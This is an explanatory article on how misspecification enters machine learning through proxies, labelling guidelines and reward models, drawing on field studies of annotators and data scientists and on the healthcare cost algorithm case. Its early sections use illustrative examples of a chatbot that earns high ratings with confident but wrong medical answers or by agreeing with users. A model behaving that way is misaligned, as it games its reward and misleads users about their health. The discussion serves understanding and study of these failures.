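# Where misspecification enters machine learning: evidence from field studies of data labelling and model building

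## Misspecification and how field studies look for it

In machine learning, misspecification is a mismatch between the goal people intend for a system and the goal encoded in its labels, rewards or metrics. Training acts only on the encoded goal. For instance, a company that wants a helpful chatbot cannot measure helpfulness itself, so it collects people's ratings of answers and trains the chatbot to earn high ratings. Helpfulness is the construct, a quality people care about but cannot observe directly. The rating is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the construct. If answers can earn high ratings without being helpful, the chatbot can do exactly what its training rewarded and still not be what the company wanted.

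In much research on misspecification, researchers train a model on a flawed objective and observe what it does. Field studies examine an earlier stage, when people put the objective into words and numbers. Social scientists and computer scientists have observed work in labelling offices, interviewed data scientists and evaluation teams, and helped data workers study their own workplaces. They have documented how an intended goal can turn into a different one during ordinary work.

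### Intended and specified objectives

Two functions make the definition more exact. Let U be the intended objective, which gives each option open to a system a value according to what its makers want. Let V be the specified objective, which values the same options according to the labels, rewards or metrics. Training pushes the system towards the option with the highest V. If p is that option, and b is the best option by the makers' own lights, then the misspecification costs them

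U(b) − U(p).

U and V nearly always differ somewhat, and much of this mismatch is harmless. It becomes harmful where optimising V selects options that rank low under U.

Suppose someone asks the chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets. A short, correct answer, which warns that the two can interact, is worth 9 out of 10 to the user, and raters give it 7. A refusal is worth 3 and gets 2. A long, friendly, neatly formatted answer that wrongly rules out any interaction is worth 1, but raters miss the mistake and give it 8. Optimising the ratings selects the long answer, which is worth 8 points less to the user than the short one. If a weaker model can produce only the other two answers, optimising the same ratings selects the short, correct one, and the user loses nothing. The harm therefore depends partly on what the model can produce, and a metric that works well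 for one model can fail for a stronger one.

Random labelling error is a separate problem from misspecification. An annotator, a person paid to label, rank, write or correct data, may click on the right-hand answer when they meant to click on the left. Such slips go in all directions, so they largely cancel out with enough labels. When most annotators prefer the long answer for the same mistaken reason, more labels only make the model more confident in the wrong ranking. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, draw on 132 publications and ten interviews to distinguish five sources of trouble in labelled data: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotator. All five can appear as labels that differ from the "ground truth" (the labels that a team treats as correct), but they need different fixes. The paper also warns against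 taking agreement between annotators as proof of quality, since annotators can all misread an unclear instruction in the same way. In measurement theory, such labels are reliable, because a second round of labelling would reproduce them, but not valid.

In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, the specification is right, but the model learns something else that also fits the training cases. For example, annotators might reliably reward correct answers, but the user's own belief might also be correct in nearly every training conversation. A chatbot that has learned to agree with the user will then score as well as one that has learned to be accurate, until a user has a false belief. In principle, we can tell the two failures apart by showing the bad answer to whoever or whatever supplies V. A high score means that V is misspecified, while a low score means that the specification was right and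 the model learned the wrong thing.

### How a model takes in a specification

In supervised learning, a model receives inputs paired with labels. It predicts a label for each input and adjusts its internal numbers to bring its prediction closer to the label provided. After many rounds, it can label inputs it has never seen. The procedure has no access to the reasons behind a label, so it trains the model to reproduce any consistent quirk in the labels.

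Chatbot developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a second model, the reward model, to them. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser shifts the language model towards higher-scoring answers.

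The standard way of fitting a reward model turns pairwise choices into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, developers adjust r until the formula

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

matches the recorded choices as closely as possible. Equal scores correspond to an even chance, and a lead of two points to a chance of about 88%. What the score captures is how often annotators choose one kind of answer over another. Whether they chose it for its accuracy or for its bullet points makes no difference to the fit.

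Much of the change RLHF makes is to a model's style. Lambert gives the example of an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model without this later training, supplied the name and then continued with text about executive orders, a gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and related training, replied in two tidy sentences. The second reply is clearly better, but the model also picks up annotators' taste in style along with their judgement of substance. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns of over-optimisation, in which the language model keeps gaining reward after its answers stop improving. Developers limit this with regularisation, for example by penalising the model for moving far from its starting point. A bias towards long answers is another known complication.

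The reward model also makes misspecification harder to distinguish from misgeneralisation. Even if annotators choose correctly, the reward model may generalise wrongly from their choices, and the chatbot then trains on a V that nobody endorsed. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, developers now often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check replaces the reward model. The specification then consists of the check and the reference answer that somebody wrote for it.

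### The chain of substitutions

People make at least five substitutions when they turn an intention into a finished system. They replace the goal with a target variable, which is the quantity or category that a model learns to predict. They turn the target variable into guidelines, the written instructions for annotators. Annotators turn the guidelines into labels. Developers then use the labels to train a model and summarize its quality in a score.

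An invented chatbot project shows what can happen at each link. Its makers want to solve users' problems, but they cannot observe what happens after the conversation, so their target variable is which of two answers a reader prefers on the spot. This leaves out all later outcomes, including whether the person with the blood-pressure tablets came to harm. The guidelines tell annotators to choose the more accurate and complete answer, but not what to do when the more complete answer is less accurate. An annotator with a few minutes to spend and no training in pharmacy reads two plausible answers to the ibuprofen question and picks the one that covers more.

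From thousands of such choices, the reward model learns that longer answers with headings tend to win. The chatbot, trained against the reward model, starts to write such answers. The team then compares the new chatbot with the old one on a fixed set of questions, using another language model as the judge and the annotators' guidelines as its instructions. The new chatbot wins more often, and the team releases it. The comparison could not reveal the fault because the judge used the same guidelines that had helped to produce it.

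The early links in the chain resemble the stages of measurement that Harvey and colleagues borrow from the social sciences. Researchers define a vague concept explicitly (systematisation), build an instrument to measure it (operationalisation), and use the instrument on particular cases (application). They also check whether the resulting measurements are reliable and valid (interrogation). In practice, a team may return to an earlier step, rewriting its guidelines when the labels look odd or changing the target variable when labels cost too much.

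Each choice in the chatbot project had a sensible local reason, but few of those reasons would be recorded in the files. An outsider could not tell from the final score which step distorted the goal. The guidelines would show that a certain kind of case wasn't covered, but not how annotators decided it. To find out, someone has to watch the work or ask the people who did it.

### What counts as field evidence

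In ethnography, a researcher spends a sustained period with a group of people, observing what they do as well as asking them about it. *Scientists’ Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials*, an anthropological study of nanoscientists, describes the aim as understanding a group "from the inside out". A researcher's lack of technical training can even help, because people are often more relaxed around an outsider with no stake in their work.

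Social scientists began to study laboratories in this way in the 1970s. Stephens and Lewis (2017), in *Doing laboratory ethnography*, describe a case close to the problem of proxies. Lewis watched a technician train twenty mice to climb a narrowing beam. Some of the mice carried a foreign gene that made them a model of Huntington's disease, and the researchers expected those mice to struggle. The technician had first laid the beam flat, but the mice did not move, so she suggested raising it. When Lewis asked whether the poor climbers were the altered mice, she said that most were, but that some mice are simply not good at climbing. The climbing times then went to the lead scientist for statistical analysis. They did not include what the technician knew about individual mice, which Lewis learned by being beside her as she worked.

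Observers of technology in use have found similar gaps between a formal design and the work around it. *Studying technology use as social practice* describes how hospital staff keep care running through small local adjustments to one another's entries and to the software. One system for entering medical orders left no room for such adjustments, and its introduction was associated with a rise in deaths.

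The anthropologist Diana Forsythe brought this kind of fieldwork to artificial intelligence in the late 1980s, at Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory. Researchers there built expert systems, programs that reason from rules that engineers obtain from a human specialist, mostly through interviews. *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems* (Forsythe and Buchanan 1989) reported pitfalls in how the engineers interviewed and in what they thought they were collecting. Forsythe later argued that the engineers' unspoken assumptions helped to explain why expert systems failed abruptly at the edge of their knowledge, a weakness the builders regarded as purely technical. The essays in Forsythe's *Studying Those Who Study Us* examine what designers take for granted about users and about knowledge. Roy's *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a student essay from MIT, accepts that the engineers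 left out tacit knowledge and relied on single experts, but puts more of the blame on the rule format, which had no room for anything else. As learning from labelled examples displaced hand-written rules, annotators and their managers took over much of the work of specifying what a system should know, and fieldworkers began to study them. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang 2020) draws on observations made in 2019 at labelling firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and a series of studies of data work has appeared since.

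Participant observation is the strongest available evidence of how a goal changes as it is turned into data. An observer can compare the guidelines with what annotators do with them, and can notice workarounds too routine for anyone to mention. But it covers few sites, and only those that let a researcher in. Both labelling firms in the 2019 fieldwork required non-disclosure agreements, which restricted what the researchers could reveal about clients, the organisations that order the labels and set the requirements.

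Interviews reach more workplaces at less cost, and are often the only way to learn why somebody made a choice months ago. But they yield people's accounts of the work, and people forget, tidy up the story, and leave out whatever seems too obvious to say, as the expert-system engineers' specialists did. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten people for an hour each over video, all of them in research roles and living in North America. Those interviews are enough to show that a problem occurs and how the people involved understand it, but not to estimate how common it is among full-time annotators elsewhere.

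Many studies loosely called ethnography rest on interviews alone. In *It's Just a Matter of Common Sense*, Forsythe (1999) objected to a related habit, the use of ethnographic techniques by people without training in them, and judged the results likely to be "superficial and unreliable", though as an anthropologist working in software design she had a professional interest in that verdict. Interviews can show that annotators report skipping the guidelines, but it takes observation to show that they actually skip them. Some projects fall between interviews and observation. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) used focus groups of one to four people and also followed the WhatsApp, Facebook, Telegram and Messenger groups where Egyptian data workers talk among themselves. A researcher's questions influence these conversations less than they influence interviews, but the evidence is still what workers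 say about the work.

Data workers have also investigated their own workplaces, through a project called the Data Workers' Inquiry. Its model goes back to a questionnaire of 100 questions that Karl Marx addressed to French workers in 1880. Miceli, Dinika and colleagues describe the project in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*. Between 2023 and 2025 the organisers paid 25 data workers from ten countries for 50 to 70 hours of work each, at €35 an hour, roughly what an entry-level academic researcher earns in Germany. The workers received training in research methods, chose their own questions, and interviewed or surveyed their colleagues. They also chose the format of their work and kept authorship of it. The 21 resulting works include podcasts, comics and written reports, and local lawyers checked each one before publication.

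A colleague can hear things that a visiting academic would not, and several of these workers described practices that their contracts forbade them to discuss. However, the organisers accepted only people who already took part in organising workers, and say openly that the research should serve that cause. Not all the recruits shared the organisers' politics, and one spoke up for neoliberal economic policies. Because of this strong selection, the inquiries are good evidence that a practice exists in a given workplace but poor evidence of how widespread it is. Most of them concern pay, insecurity and psychological harm, so they bear on misspecification indirectly, through the conditions in which people produce labels. A short film by Yasser Yousef Alrayes on the inadequate training of annotators in Syria relates most directly to the labels themselves.

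*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) describes a second project of this kind, in which ACMU, a union of African content moderators, worked with the data-rights organisation PersonalData.IO. The two groups met weekly for seven months from August 2024 and combined what the members knew about the companies in the trade into a map. It is hard to learn who supplies whom by other means, because usually only a small part of the supply chain is visible to one annotator or from one office.

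Journalists can often name companies that researchers under non-disclosure agreements cannot. Miceli and colleagues cite two reports from 2023, one in TIME by Billy Perrigo on the low pay of workers who helped to make ChatGPT safer, and one in the Wall Street Journal by Karen Hao and Deepa Seetharaman on the toll of such work. This kind of reporting is strongest on wages, contracts and named firms, but it tends to cover striking cases and seldom follows a single label from instruction to decision.

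The remaining evidence is what laboratories report about themselves. Lambert describes cutting-edge research on training as often hidden within large technology companies, so a developer's own account may be the only one of how a reward or metric went wrong. But the developer also decides what to publish. An admission that embarrasses the company therefore deserves more trust than an announcement that it has fixed the problem, and when a company reports no fault, outsiders usually cannot tell whether it looked for one.

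## Choosing what the model should predict

A supervised model can only learn a target variable that somebody has recorded for many past cases, but most projects start with a vaguer goal. An employer may want to hire good salespeople, but its records contain no measure of "good", so it might train a model to predict applicants' sales figures instead. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, use this example to introduce problem formulation, which means turning a broad aim into a question that can be answered with data.

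This step is not easy even for people trained in machine learning. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) asked 37 students who had taken at least one machine learning course to define a prediction task in a field of their choice. In the group that chose organ transplants, some students wrote that the model would decide who should receive an organ, while others wrote that it would predict whether a person would receive one at a given hospital. A model can learn the second task from hospital records, but it will then reproduce the hospital's past decisions, including the bad ones. The students had half an hour and did not have to consider a client, budget or dataset, all of which do much to determine the target in a company.

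### From lead quality to a credit score

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* draws on fieldwork at a large American e-commerce and media company, which it calls DataVector, where one of the paper's two authors worked as a data scientist from June to November 2017. The fieldwork included more than 50 interviews and produced over 400 pages of notes. The paper follows a project for CarCorp, a DataVector subsidiary that sells "leads" to car dealers. A lead is a set of details about someone who wants a car loan but has a low credit score (between 300 and 600) or little credit history. Dealers who receive poor leads may stop buying them, so CarCorp's project manager wanted to use data science to improve lead quality.

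Staff disagreed about what made a lead high quality. Some judged a lead by the person's salary, others by whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They all agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, and then narrowed quality to financeability, meaning whether the dealer could arrange a loan for that person. Since dealers have different approval rules, a lead that suits one can be useless to another. The task became matching each lead with the dealer most likely to finance it.

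To learn this, a model needs records of whom each dealer approved. CarCorp had processed nearly two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told it what happened next, because they gained little from reporting back. The data scientists said they could not do the matching without such records and advised the company to invest in collecting them. Meanwhile, both teams looked for a substitute in the data they already had.

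They settled on credit scores. Ron, a business analyst, explained that two people with the same age, income and housing payment could have very different scores, so a dealer could finance one and not the other. CarCorp could not tell such people apart because US law barred it from obtaining exact scores without a person's consent, and people had no reason to give consent to a company that made no lending decisions. For about 10% of its leads, however, it had an approximate range from a business partner or another agency. Adding this range as an input improved CarCorp's predictions of financeability, so the business team asked whether machine learning could treat the range as the target and predict it for the other 90%.

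The suppliers' score ranges did not line up. One supplier might use 476–525 where another used 451–500 and 501–550. Market analysis and word of mouth in the trade suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of approval. Predicting only whether a score was above or below 500 made most of the mismatches irrelevant. But the 476–525 range straddled that threshold and held many records, including those of the borderline applicants whom CarCorp most needed to classify correctly. Alex, the data scientist on the project, tried many ways of separating them, but at best the models did slightly better than chance. Free tax statistics by postcode did not help. Alex could not tell whether data from the credit bureau Experian would help unless the team bought it, and they decided not to. Two months later the company halted the project.

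Each substitution avoided a real obstacle but left out part of the original aim. Using dealers' past approvals would have carried over any prejudice or poor judgement behind them. The 500 threshold removed the differences between dealers, so CarCorp could no longer have used even a perfect model to decide where to send a lead.

The change would have mattered to borrowers too. Under the matching version, nearly everyone would have had some chance of reaching a dealer, since the system would have looked for the dealer most likely to lend to them. Under the threshold version, people with scores below 500 might have reached no dealer, even if dealers had financed similar people before. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was fairer, because it would have catered to dealers' existing preferences, whereas a threshold might have introduced dealers to borrowers they used to overlook.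 Neither version went into use, so these effects are deduced from the designs. The staff did not debate such effects, and their choice depended much more on the availability and price of data and the accuracy of the models.

By November, Ron could still recount the earlier definitions, but he judged the project and explained its failure in terms of the last proxy. He said there is about one reason for good credit and a thousand reasons for bad credit, so people at the low end of the scale are hard to tell apart. He thought a model could have separated a score of 750 from one of 450. That may well explain why Alex could not separate 490 from 510, but it doesn't address the dealers who never reported back or whether 500 was a good measure of lead quality.

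This is a single project, which the researchers chose because the work of formulating the problem was unusually visible. They report similar dynamics in several other projects at the company. Managers and analysts shaped the target as much as data scientists did, which fits what Passi and Jackson found in a related study of trust in corporate data science.

### How a chain of proxies weakens

Nobody measured how closely CarCorp's proxies tracked one another, but an invented example shows how losses can compound. Let G be the goal and P₁, P₂ and P₃ three successive proxies, all scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that each correlates at 0.8 with the one before it:

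P₁ = 0.8G + 0.6e₁
P₂ = 0.8P₁ + 0.6e₂
P₃ = 0.8P₂ + 0.6e₃

If the errors e₁, e₂ and e₃ are independent of G and of each other, the correlation between G and the final proxy, P₃, is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Each link looks strong, but P₃ accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in G. If all the quantities are also normally distributed, the top 10% of cases by P₃ average 0.9 standard deviations above the mean on G, compared with about 1.8 for the top 10% by G itself.

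The overall correlation of 0.51 depends on the independence assumption. If dealers undervalue reliable people with irregular incomes, and credit scores undervalue the same people again, the correlation is lower. If a later proxy captures something that an earlier one missed, it is higher. Three links of 0.8 are compatible with an overall correlation anywhere from −0.35 to 1. A team therefore cannot validate its final proxy by checking that each step was reasonable. It has to compare that proxy directly with the goal, or with the best available measure of it, even if only for a small sample.

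### How data scientists settle on a target

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, looked for the same kind of work in other organisations. In late 2023 they interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare. Each described a past project and then discussed possible targets for an imaginary one, such as a model to find students at academic risk. The interviewees had mostly started with whatever data their organisation held, rather than starting with a concept and collecting data to fit it, as in textbook measurement. The paper calls this approach bricolage, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making do with the materials at hand.

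The interviewees weighed five criteria when choosing a target: validity (whether it captures the intended construct), predictive performance (how accurately a model can predict it), simplicity (whether colleagues could understand and maintain the result), portability (whether the same definition would work at another school or clinic), and resource requirements.

Interviewees often compromised on validity. Several had firm cut-offs for predictive performance. One would proceed only if a model reached an AU-ROC of 0.7, meaning it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one 70% of the time. Validity has no such number, and interviewees relaxed their standard for it when a better target would have been complicated or expensive, or when the stakes seemed low. One who worked on a mathematics tutoring platform accepted an imperfect measure partly because the results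 would not decide anything like university admissions.

When a target failed on some criterion, the data scientists used one of five strategies. One was swapping, or replacing one outcome with another, and it provided the clearest case of choosing predictability over validity. A researcher who wanted to predict complications of diabetes began with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney function. The model did better, but its inputs included biological markers closely related to the definition of the new outcome, so it was unclear how much it was predicting. The researcher tolerated this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, and would have worried more about a model for use in a clinic. Guerdan and colleagues also class CarCorp's move to credit scores as swapping. They say that fieldwork lasted eighteen months, but the original paper reports six.

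Piggybacking means borrowing a formulation from earlier work. One team building an automatic essay grader adopted the most prominent accuracy measure in the literature and found that the resulting model almost never gave the top mark. Some students rewrote their essays 30 to 60 times trying to get it. Composing combines several outcomes into one. An interviewee measured students' "work ethic" as the gap between their school grades and the grades predicted from their test scores. Students with low values were more willing to copy homework, which gives the measure some support, but the same gap could also reflect illness, a job after school or a strict teacher.

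The remaining two strategies, bridging and refining, brought a target closer to the construct. In bridging, a team trains on an easily obtained measure and checks it against a better one that is available for only a few cases. One company used pupils' behaviour in an early software lesson as a measure of reading ability, after comparing it with proper test scores from a small fraction of schools. CarCorp's team never had the data to make such a direct comparison. In refining, a team adjusts a definition bit by bit. A data scientist working on animal diseases went through 20 to 30 rounds with vets, looking for misclassified animals and rewriting the rules each time.

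Sometimes no strategy works. One interviewee built a model to find patients at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results accurately. But the clinic wanted to screen everyone who came in, and only patients who already looked ill to a doctor had test results. The accuracy figures would not have revealed this problem. The interviewee found no way round it and ended the project, although it had strong support and was nearly finished.

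The paper uses the term "standard erosion" for the lowering of a criterion over successive rounds of reformulation. It suggests that teams set a minimum standard for each criterion before they begin, and stop if they cannot meet it. Nobody has tested whether this works, and a minimum for validity is hard to write down for the same reason that teams compromise on it. The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks, so the study cannot show how common each compromise is.

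### Predicting healthcare cost instead of need

CarCorp abandoned its model before it could affect anyone, but harm from an algorithm has been measured in American healthcare. Hospitals there use commercial algorithms to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one. The researchers had its inputs, scores and target variable, along with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but its target was each patient's total medical costs over the year.

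Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified people for the programme, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. Their scores were the same because the algorithm predicted costs, and less money was spent on Black patients' care. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to discrimination, lower trust in doctors and barriers that poorer patients face as likely causes. The algorithm did not use race as an input and predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who checked it only against costs would have passed it.

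The researchers also trained three new models in the same way, each on a different target. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model ranked highest.

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
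| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models perform fairly similarly on the usual measures, but the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubles when the target changes from total costs to chronic conditions. Doctors, who made many of the final enrolment decisions, corrected little of this disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health at each score had been chosen.

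The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. When the researchers changed the prediction target from cost to an index combining health and cost, excess chronic conditions among Black patients fell 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. The count of conditions is itself a proxy for illness, since people who see doctors less often receive fewer diagnoses. That would tend to hide illness among Black patients, so the true gap may be wider.

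Cost was a convenient choice for the manufacturer, because insurers already record it in detail, and a common one. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The manufacturer's choice looks like piggybacking, but these data cannot confirm that, because no fieldworker observed the decision.

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, isolated the effect of the label more strictly, using synthetic records that the original researchers had released. They trained two models with the same inputs and method, one to predict cost and the other to predict the number of chronic conditions, and treated both outputs as predictions of illness. Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost reduced the Black–White gap in prediction error by 0.47 conditions, to 0.13.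 The cost model also overestimated women's illness relative to men's by 0.73 conditions, which a check for race alone would have missed. Because the records are synthetic, the exact figures may not hold for real patients. Modenesi and colleagues add that their audit worked only because they had a better outcome to compare with.

Some researchers have tried to catch badly chosen targets before release. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The question is a good one, but a team could easily have answered yes for cost, since sicker patients cost more on average. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a statistical test instead. Developers name some acceptable stand-ins for their goal and one thing the model must not be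 predicting, then compare how well the model's scores predict each.

In Coston's example, a model trained to predict law students' first-year grades passed the test for gender but failed it for race, as did a version trained to conceal race. Coston treats a failure as inconclusive, but recommends that developers reconsider the problem formulation before adjusting the model if the failure persists with more data. The result for race should be interpreted with care because 93% of the students were white. Predicting a 93% chance of being white for every student gives a log loss (a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities) of about 0.25, while predicting a 50% chance of above-median grades gives 0.69. A score can therefore seem to predict race better than grades while carrying little information about either. In this case, the model probably did predict race better, since its scores correlated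 at 0.39 with race and only 0.22 with first-year grades. The test also requires somebody to suspect in advance what the model might be predicting instead of its intended target.

### Whether there was a goal to miss

Misspecification seems to require that somebody already had a goal. Passi and Barocas write that they did not observe a project "working in the service of an established goal". In their view, the quality of a lead did not exist until the staff decided how to define and measure it. If so, there was no fixed U for the credit-score target to depart from, and it is hard to see what the staff could have got wrong.

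The objection holds for part of the CarCorp case. Whether the company should follow dealers' habits or challenge them is a choice between values, which facts about lead quality can't settle. Calling either option misspecified would only present a preference as a fact.

A vague aim can still rule out some targets. We can treat it as a set of possible goals, U₁, U₂ and so on, each a reasonable reading of what people wanted. A target is misspecified if another available target does better on every one of these goals. For example, suppose a particular dealer would gladly finance a person with a score of 490. If a system discards this person, the dealer loses a sale, CarCorp loses a satisfied client and the borrower loses a loan, so none of them would call that an improvement in lead quality.

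The healthcare case passes this stricter test, because total cost was a worse target than avoidable cost whether the aim was to save money or to help the sickest patients. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice if the programmes were partly meant to save money. They also note that such programmes do not lower all costs, and work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital. On that reading, the relevant target is avoidable cost. As the table shows, the model trained on avoidable costs found more of those costs than the model trained on total costs, and more chronic illness as well.

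A model can also be judged by how well it serves the people it affects, although failing them is not always misspecification. A care-management programme exists to meet patients' needs, so those needs are part of its goal whatever its developers had in mind, and researchers can measure them. CarCorp's stated purpose, by contrast, was to keep dealers as customers. A model that did this well but treated borrowers badly would have been correctly specified, and the borrowers' objection would be to the purpose itself.

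Goals that form during the work make misspecification harder to notice. Once a team thinks of a good lead as one that scores above 500, the target matches the goal by definition. A dated note of the original aim, with a few examples of leads that everyone considered good, would let the team check the target against that aim. The team might still decide that the original aim was wrong, but it would have to acknowledge the change explicitly.

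## Writing the labelling instructions

Once a team has chosen a target variable, it has to explain it to the annotators who will supply the labels. They often work for another company, in another country, and never speak to the team. The client sends guidelines, a manager turns them into a briefing, and the annotators apply them to thousands of cases. The goal can change because the client asked for the wrong categories, or because the guidelines left some cases undecided and a manager or annotator had to decide them.

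### Three projects in Sofia and Buenos Aires

Miceli and colleagues followed this process at two labelling firms in the summer of 2019. The one in Buenos Aires employed about 200 data workers, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods. The one in Sofia had three salaried employees and a pool of about 60 freelancers, all refugees and migrants from the Middle East, who mostly worked from home. The researchers spent several weeks watching the work and did 24 interviews. Most were at the two firms, and the rest were with managers at larger labelling companies and staff at a Berlin company that orders labelled images. Many annotators in Sofia spoke limited English, so the interviewers asked some of them to demonstrate a task instead of describing it.

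In one of the Sofia projects, a Spanish client wanted labels for photographs of damaged cars. The client supplied its own software and a PDF with step-by-step instructions. Annotators picked the damaged part from a list, drew a polygon around the damage, and classified its type and severity. Eva, the firm's founder, believed the client was building an app that would let drivers report damage to insurers or car rental companies. Ali, who briefed the annotators and reviewed their polygons every day, did not know what the labels were for. He had not asked, because clients' instructions normally contained everything he needed.

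Ali could follow the procedure without knowing its purpose, but the purpose determines which mistakes matter. An insurer estimating a repair bill might need to know exactly how far a scratch extends, while a rental company checking for new damage might accept a rough outline as long as no scratch is missed. Ali paid special attention to precise outlines, but could not know whether that was the best use of the annotators' time. When annotators labelled similar damage differently, the firm brought them into the office for what Eva called alignment meetings. These could make the labels more consistent, but could not show whether the agreed way of labelling suited the client's product.

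A large company in Buenos Aires gave several labelling firms the same trial project to choose between them. The firms had to count and classify the vehicles entering a petrol station, using camera footage. Unusually, the company let the annotators choose the categories, asking only that they be logical and not overlap. Three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst started watching the first hour of video, and some of them lost count within minutes. They then agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, and added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks as they went. They were unsure whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed a separate category.

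The team could not settle these questions from the footage, because the right categories depended on what the company wanted to do with the counts. Nati, the quality analyst, described the team's method: "We try to guess what the client would value the most." To save time, the team gave each annotator a single category to count. Nati worried that nobody would check the counts, since the client would not pay for a second count. Dividing the work this way also made vague boundaries riskier. If the person counting cars thinks a vehicle is an SUV, and the person counting SUVs thinks it is a car, neither counts it.

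The annotators were free to apply their own view of the vehicles, but they tried to imagine the client's instead. Elisabeth, the reviewer, remembered an earlier project in which she had been sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it. She concluded that she had been wrong all along. She had misjudged what the client wanted, but she might still have been right about what was in the images, and the firm's procedure did not distinguish between the two. When asked to define quality, people at both firms and the managers elsewhere all said much the same thing, that it meant doing what the client expects.

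The third project, again in Sofia, involved everyday photographs such as selfies and family groups. A Bulgarian company wanted labels for a facial recognition model. Its emailed instructions were to draw a box around each face and label the person's sex, age band and ethnicity. The permitted ethnicities were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. Annotators also had to give each image five keywords of their choice.

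These instructions have obvious gaps. The list mixes nationalities with much broader groups, and the only label for a Black person from Africa or Europe is "Afroamerican". It has no clear place for an Arab or Persian face, although about 98% of the firm's workers were refugees from the Middle East. The age bands overlap at 2, 16 and 65, and it is hard to tell from a photograph whether someone is over or under 65. But Ali was surprised when the researcher raised this difficulty. He zoomed in on the skin around a woman's eyes and said that everything was clear. He also gave the lower age limit for an adult woman as 15, although it was 16 in the email. None of the annotators had asked him anything about the project, and he considered it easier to manage than most.

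Miceli and colleagues did not study a finished model trained on the labels, so they cannot say how much damage any of these choices did. They do show that a firm can apply a client's categories without anyone there comparing them with the product's purpose.

### Why annotators do not query unclear guidelines

Annotators may ask no questions because the work is easy, which is what Ali concluded. They also ask none when each is confident of a different interpretation, when they all share an interpretation that the client did not intend, or when they keep their doubts to themselves.

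Annotators at both firms were often confident about the labels. They called them self-evident, and in most cases the client's categories matched their own way of seeing the images. They also assumed that the client knew best, because it knew the product and sometimes had taken the photographs. Miceli and colleagues use the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term "naturalization" for how people come to see somebody's choice of categories as the way things are. Annotators who don't know the purpose of the labels are especially likely to miss an ambiguity, because they have nothing to test the categories against.

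When annotators had doubts, they usually took them to a superior rather than discussing them with each other. In Buenos Aires, a question went from the annotator to the reviewer, the team leader, the quality department and finally the client, and anyone along the way could answer it. A guideline might therefore cause dozens of questions and still look clear to the client, who hears only those nobody else could settle.

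Labelling firms and their workers also had reasons not to question instructions. Anna, an intern at the Sofia firm, said it was difficult to explain categories such as race and gender when managers and workers had different first languages. She suspected that clients preferred a supplier "that doesn't ask too many questions". Eva considered the face project one of her firm's most controversial, but doubted that her clients would spend time or money on such concerns. Other firms discouraged questions more directly. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The data-production dispositif* found that outsourcing companies' instruction documents constantly reminded workers that they could be reprimanded or fired for not following the instructions. Short deadlines give annotators another reason to accept instructions as written.

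A lack of questions from annotators is strong evidence that a guideline is clear only if they usually ask about unclear ones. Suppose a client thinks a guideline is equally likely to be clear or unclear, and that annotators never ask about clear ones. If they ask about nine out of ten unclear guidelines, a lack of questions raises the probability that this one is clear from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91%. If they ask about only one in ten, the probability rises to just 1/(1 + 0.9), or 53%. Clients therefore need to make asking easy before they treat silence as evidence that a guideline is clear.

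### How requesters explain bad labels

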